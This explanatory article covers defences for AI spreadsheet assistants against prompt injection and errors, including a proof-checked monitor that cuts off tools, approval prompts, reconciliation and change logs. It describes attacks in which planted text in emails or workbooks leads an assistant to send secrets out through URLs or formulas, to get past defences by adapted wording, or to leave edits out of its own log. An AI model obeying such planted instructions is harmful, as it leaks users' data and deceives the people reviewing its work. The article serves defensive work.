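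Reviewers need to consider these permissions together. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant is secure if it can only read an inbox or only fetch web pages. If it can do both, it leaks data, because an email can contain instructions about which page to fetch.

### Cutting off outgoing requests

Dongol's main result concerns assistants that commit to a plan before reading anything from outsiders. A separate program, the monitor, handles every tool request and every item the assistant reads, and can refuse either. For example, Alice might ask for a summary of an email. The assistant looks up her account number as part of the task, then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. If the assistant fetches that address, the attacker's server receives the number.

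Under the rule that Dongol analyses, as soon as the assistant reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use, such as fetching a web page. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the attempt, and Alice gets her summary. The tools become available again only in a new session, with nothing kept from the email.

Dongol defines a leak by comparing the assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The assistant is secure if planted text never lets an attacker learn anything about the user's data that the attacker could not also learn from the reference version. Suppose Alice's plan sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Obeying a planted instruction to send the calendar then reveals nothing extra, but obeying one to add her password reset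 code does.

The proof compares the two versions step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the assistant has no planted instruction to obey, so both versions do the same thing. After that read, the versions differ only in the extra requests that planted text causes. The monitor refuses each of these requests without the attacker seeing any sign of it, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order from both versions. This holds for any plan, no matter how readily the model obeys planted instructions. Dongol verified the proof with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

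The assistant has to lose its tools by the time it first reads untrusted content, such as the email. If it loses them only after reading the email and then a secret, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret out first. If it loses them after reading the email but before reading the secret, the instruction can still make it send out data it remembers from earlier.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

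- The assistant fixes its plan in advance. The proof does not cover an assistant whose model chooses every step as it goes.
- Every tool request and every untrusted item passes through the monitor.
- The attacker cannot see refusals, and displaying an answer does not itself contact an outside server, for instance by loading a picture.
- Each planted instruction causes a single request, and the model does not decide when to obey by looking at the secret or at the monitor's replies.

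Spreadsheets could easily break the third assumption. In the attack on Claude for Excel, Excel sent the figures out when it calculated a formula that loads a picture, so blocking only the assistant's own web access would not have stopped the attack. The monitor would also have to treat writing a formula that can access the network as a way of sending data.

Starting a new session also clears less in a workbook than in a chat. According to Anthropic, reopening Claude in a workbook brings back the most recent conversation unless the user selects "New chat". Even in a new chat, the planted text is still in the sheet, so the monitor would have to cut off the tools again as soon as the assistant read it. Dongol also shows that planted text can leak data by changing a stored value that the plan later sends legitimately. This is relevant to workbooks, which consist of stored values and which people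 routinely send to one another.

The rule forbids some ordinary work. After reading a supplier's price list, the assistant could not look up an exchange rate or email a summary until a new session. The user could avoid part of this problem by asking for the exchange rate first. That would not work if the lookup depended on the price list, as it would for the websites of the suppliers named there. The proof does not measure how much work the rule prevents, and a monitor that refused every request would also count as secure.

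Dongol also found a small gap in lists of allowed addresses. A planted instruction can tell the assistant to fetch an allowed page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the assistant fetched the allowed page learns the secret, even though neither address contains any data. Each request reveals only one yes-or-no answer, far less than the whole financial model that PromptArmor's attacks extracted.

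### Training the model to resist

AI developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and newer models generally do this better. This training causes the user little inconvenience because the assistant keeps all its tools.

Test results can overstate how well a safeguard works. Dongol cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting their wording. The reported attack success rates for most of those defences had been near zero. Måløy also adapted his wording to get past Microsoft's first fix for Copilot in Word. One of the twelve defences marks text from outsiders and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Dongol shows that marking alone cannot guarantee security, because it works only if the model complies.

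A failure rate that is low for one user can still give an attacker who targets many workbooks a good chance of success. If a model follows 1 percent of planted instructions, someone who opens one affected workbook has a 99 percent chance of avoiding harm. But if an attacker plants the instruction in 100 workbooks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

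Any such rate applies to one model, and users may not know which one they have. Copilot in Excel supports models from Anthropic and OpenAI and by default chooses one automatically, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*. A good result for one model therefore does not show how well Copilot resists attacks in a given session. As of December 2026, Anthropic still told customers to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets, so it evidently does not consider training sufficient.

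### Approving the exact action

Approval prompts differ in what the user approves. PromptArmor found that the GPT for Excel and Sheets add-in asked for approval once per session and could then make further edits without asking. Anthropic asks users to confirm each operation it considers risky. In June, its list of risky operations included functions that fetch outside data, run commands or open files.

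Dongol compares approving a tool with approving an exact message. With tool approval, Alice approves her reply to an email, and the monitor allows any one outgoing message. A planted instruction uses that permission to send private data, and Alice's reply never goes out. With exact-message approval, the monitor allows only the text Alice approved, so that is all the attacker can receive. An attacker who can time the message precisely may still learn whether a secret equals Alice's reply, but this will rarely matter in a spreadsheet.

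This strongly supports showing the whole formula, including the web address, and asking for approval again if any part of it changes. The approval prompt must also cover every way the assistant can act, including scripts, which bypassed the approval setting in PromptArmor's attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

The proof assumes that Alice reads what she approves. The history of macro warnings suggests that many people will not, especially if a prompt appears often. Few ordinary budgets need a formula that contacts an outside server, so a prompt reserved for those formulas would rarely appear. An administrator's list of allowed addresses is even more dependable, because a busy user does not have to judge an unfamiliar address.

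### Checking totals against an independent source

These limits don't help if the assistant gets a figure wrong. Reconciliation, comparing a result with a figure from another source, can reveal an error whatever its cause. Thorne and Collins recommend it because it allows for errors that may already have happened and does not depend on the developer being careful.

Suppose a charity asks an assistant to summarise the grants it paid in June, and a member of staff then looks up the payments on the bank statement.

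| | Assistant's summary | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| North | £12,400 | |
| South | £9,150 | |
| East | £7,800 | |
| West | £10,650 | |
| Total | £40,000 | £42,350 |
| Number of grants | 36 | 37 |

The four regions add up to £40,000, so a check inside the workbook would pass. The bank statement shows that one grant of £2,350 is missing. The member of staff searches for that amount and finds a grant in the East with no region entered. With this grant included, both totals are £42,350.

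The same comparison would catch some attacks. If planted text made the assistant halve the South's figure, the comparison would show that the corrected total was £4,575 too low, even if nobody found the text. But if the assistant moved £4,575 from the South to the North, the total would still match. Checking the regional figures requires a separate source for each, such as the signed grant agreements. A person should always take the comparison figure directly from the source, because an assistant could miscopy it into the workbook.

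Reconciliation also works only while people keep doing it. John Rusnak, a trader at the American bank Allfirst, hid $691 million in losses for four years. Thorne and Collins report that he manipulated spreadsheet data and persuaded a supervisor that his paperwork did not need reconciling. The fraud was discovered when somebody noticed that the reconciliation had stopped.

### Matching the review to the decision

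No organisation can afford a team inspection of every workbook an assistant produces. Thorne and Collins advise organisations to identify the spreadsheets behind important decisions, give each an owner, and control who changes them. A design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh contained a ventilation error for eight years. The finished building was unsafe to open and needed £16 million of further work. A few hours of expert review would have cost far less, although a reviewer might have missed the error.

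Anthropic does not recommend using Claude for Excel on final client work without human review, or on audit-critical calculations without verification. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for a plan that names the sheets and ranges it will change, and duplicating the file before important work.

Professional bodies have also published advice, though an article for members has less authority than a standard. *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function* (Bastick, 2025), published by the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a test of the function, which has since been withdrawn. Bastick asked it to project the sales of five products over five years. One result was 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every figure in the final year was wrong. An error of less than 0.1 percent is almost impossible to notice by reading, and the cell contained only the written request, so there was no calculation to inspect.

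Bastick also passed on Microsoft's advice to use ordinary formulas for calculations. This advice still applies to newer assistants, because a reviewer can inspect the formula when the model writes it and Excel does the arithmetic.

### Keeping a record of changes

Reviewers can use a change log to find which cells to check. In June, Anthropic said Claude highlights the cells it changes, adds comments, and can list its actions on a separate sheet. By December, Anthropic had added Claude for Excel sessions to the Compliance API, which provides activity records to Enterprise customers, but not to the enterprise audit logs.

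A log that the assistant writes inside the workbook is a weak defence against planted text, because that text could include an instruction to leave something out of the log. Thorne and Collins similarly distinguish mistakes from fraud, in which somebody deliberately makes a spreadsheet look right. They recommend restricted access, protected formulas, version history and independent review to guard against fraud.

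The duplicate that OpenAI recommends can provide a more independent record. An ordinary program can compare the two files cell by cell and list every typed value and formula that differs. This comparison would find a halved sales figure whether or not the assistant reported the edit. It should leave out calculated results, because one changed input can alter thousands of them. It cannot show whether an edit was correct.

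### Sharing flat copies

A workbook needs to be checked for hidden data before it leaves the organisation. Thorne and Collins recommend sending a CSV file or a PDF instead of the original workbook, because neither contains hidden sheets or the stored records behind summary tables. In 2016 Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets with the personal data of thousands of staff hidden in them. The files stayed online for ten months, and the hospitals received a £185,000 penalty.

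The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told public authorities in November 2023 to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests. Similar breaches continued, including one in which South Gloucestershire Council exposed the details of 625 people in hidden worksheets. Thorne and Collins conclude that organisations should build the restriction into their release process, because people forget guidance.

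The recipient of a flat copy loses the formulas and cannot check the calculation. If the copy is a CSV file, it needs the same neutralising as any other export. The sender should open the copy before releasing it, because rows that were hidden in the workbook may now be visible.

### Changing how spreadsheets work

Some errors come from the rules of the spreadsheet program. If a formula adds up rows 2 to 7 and somebody inserts a row directly below them, the formula usually leaves out the new row. Sorting a table can also move different data into the cells a formula refers to, so the formula uses the wrong data.

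Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) built Kale, a spreadsheet that removes many of these problems. A formula in Kale can refer to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not to part of a row or column. A reference to a whole column automatically includes new rows, and a reference to a particular row follows that row when somebody sorts the table. Twelve people did four tasks in Google Sheets and thirteen did them in Kale. The table shows how many were left with each error, excluding people who could not have encountered it.

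| Situation | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| New rows at the ends of a list of classes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| New students below a gradebook | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting rows that a formula uses | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting cells that have names | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| New column beside a partial-row average | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Moving rows that a formula uses | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

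Kale eliminated the error in the first four situations. It did not help with the partial-row average, because that formula had to list individual cells and did not include the new one.

The two errors in the last row were new. Two people who were asked to swap the pay rates of two jobs moved the rows and exchanged the job titles. The result looked correct, but Kale's references followed the moved rows, so the average still used the old pay rates. Coblenz and colleagues suggest that experience with traditional spreadsheets had shaped these users' expectations.

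Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many formulas they got right. The researchers designed the tasks to trigger these errors, so the rates do not show how often they occur at work. Moving to Kale would take some effort, as the researchers spent a median of 15 minutes converting each of 60 existing spreadsheets, and they left out any that linked several sheets.

Kale's rules apply to every edit, so they should also protect formulas when an AI assistant inserts or sorts rows. The study did not test this, because participants were not allowed to use AI tools. An assistant that edits as if Excel's rules applied might make the same mistake as the two people who moved the rows.
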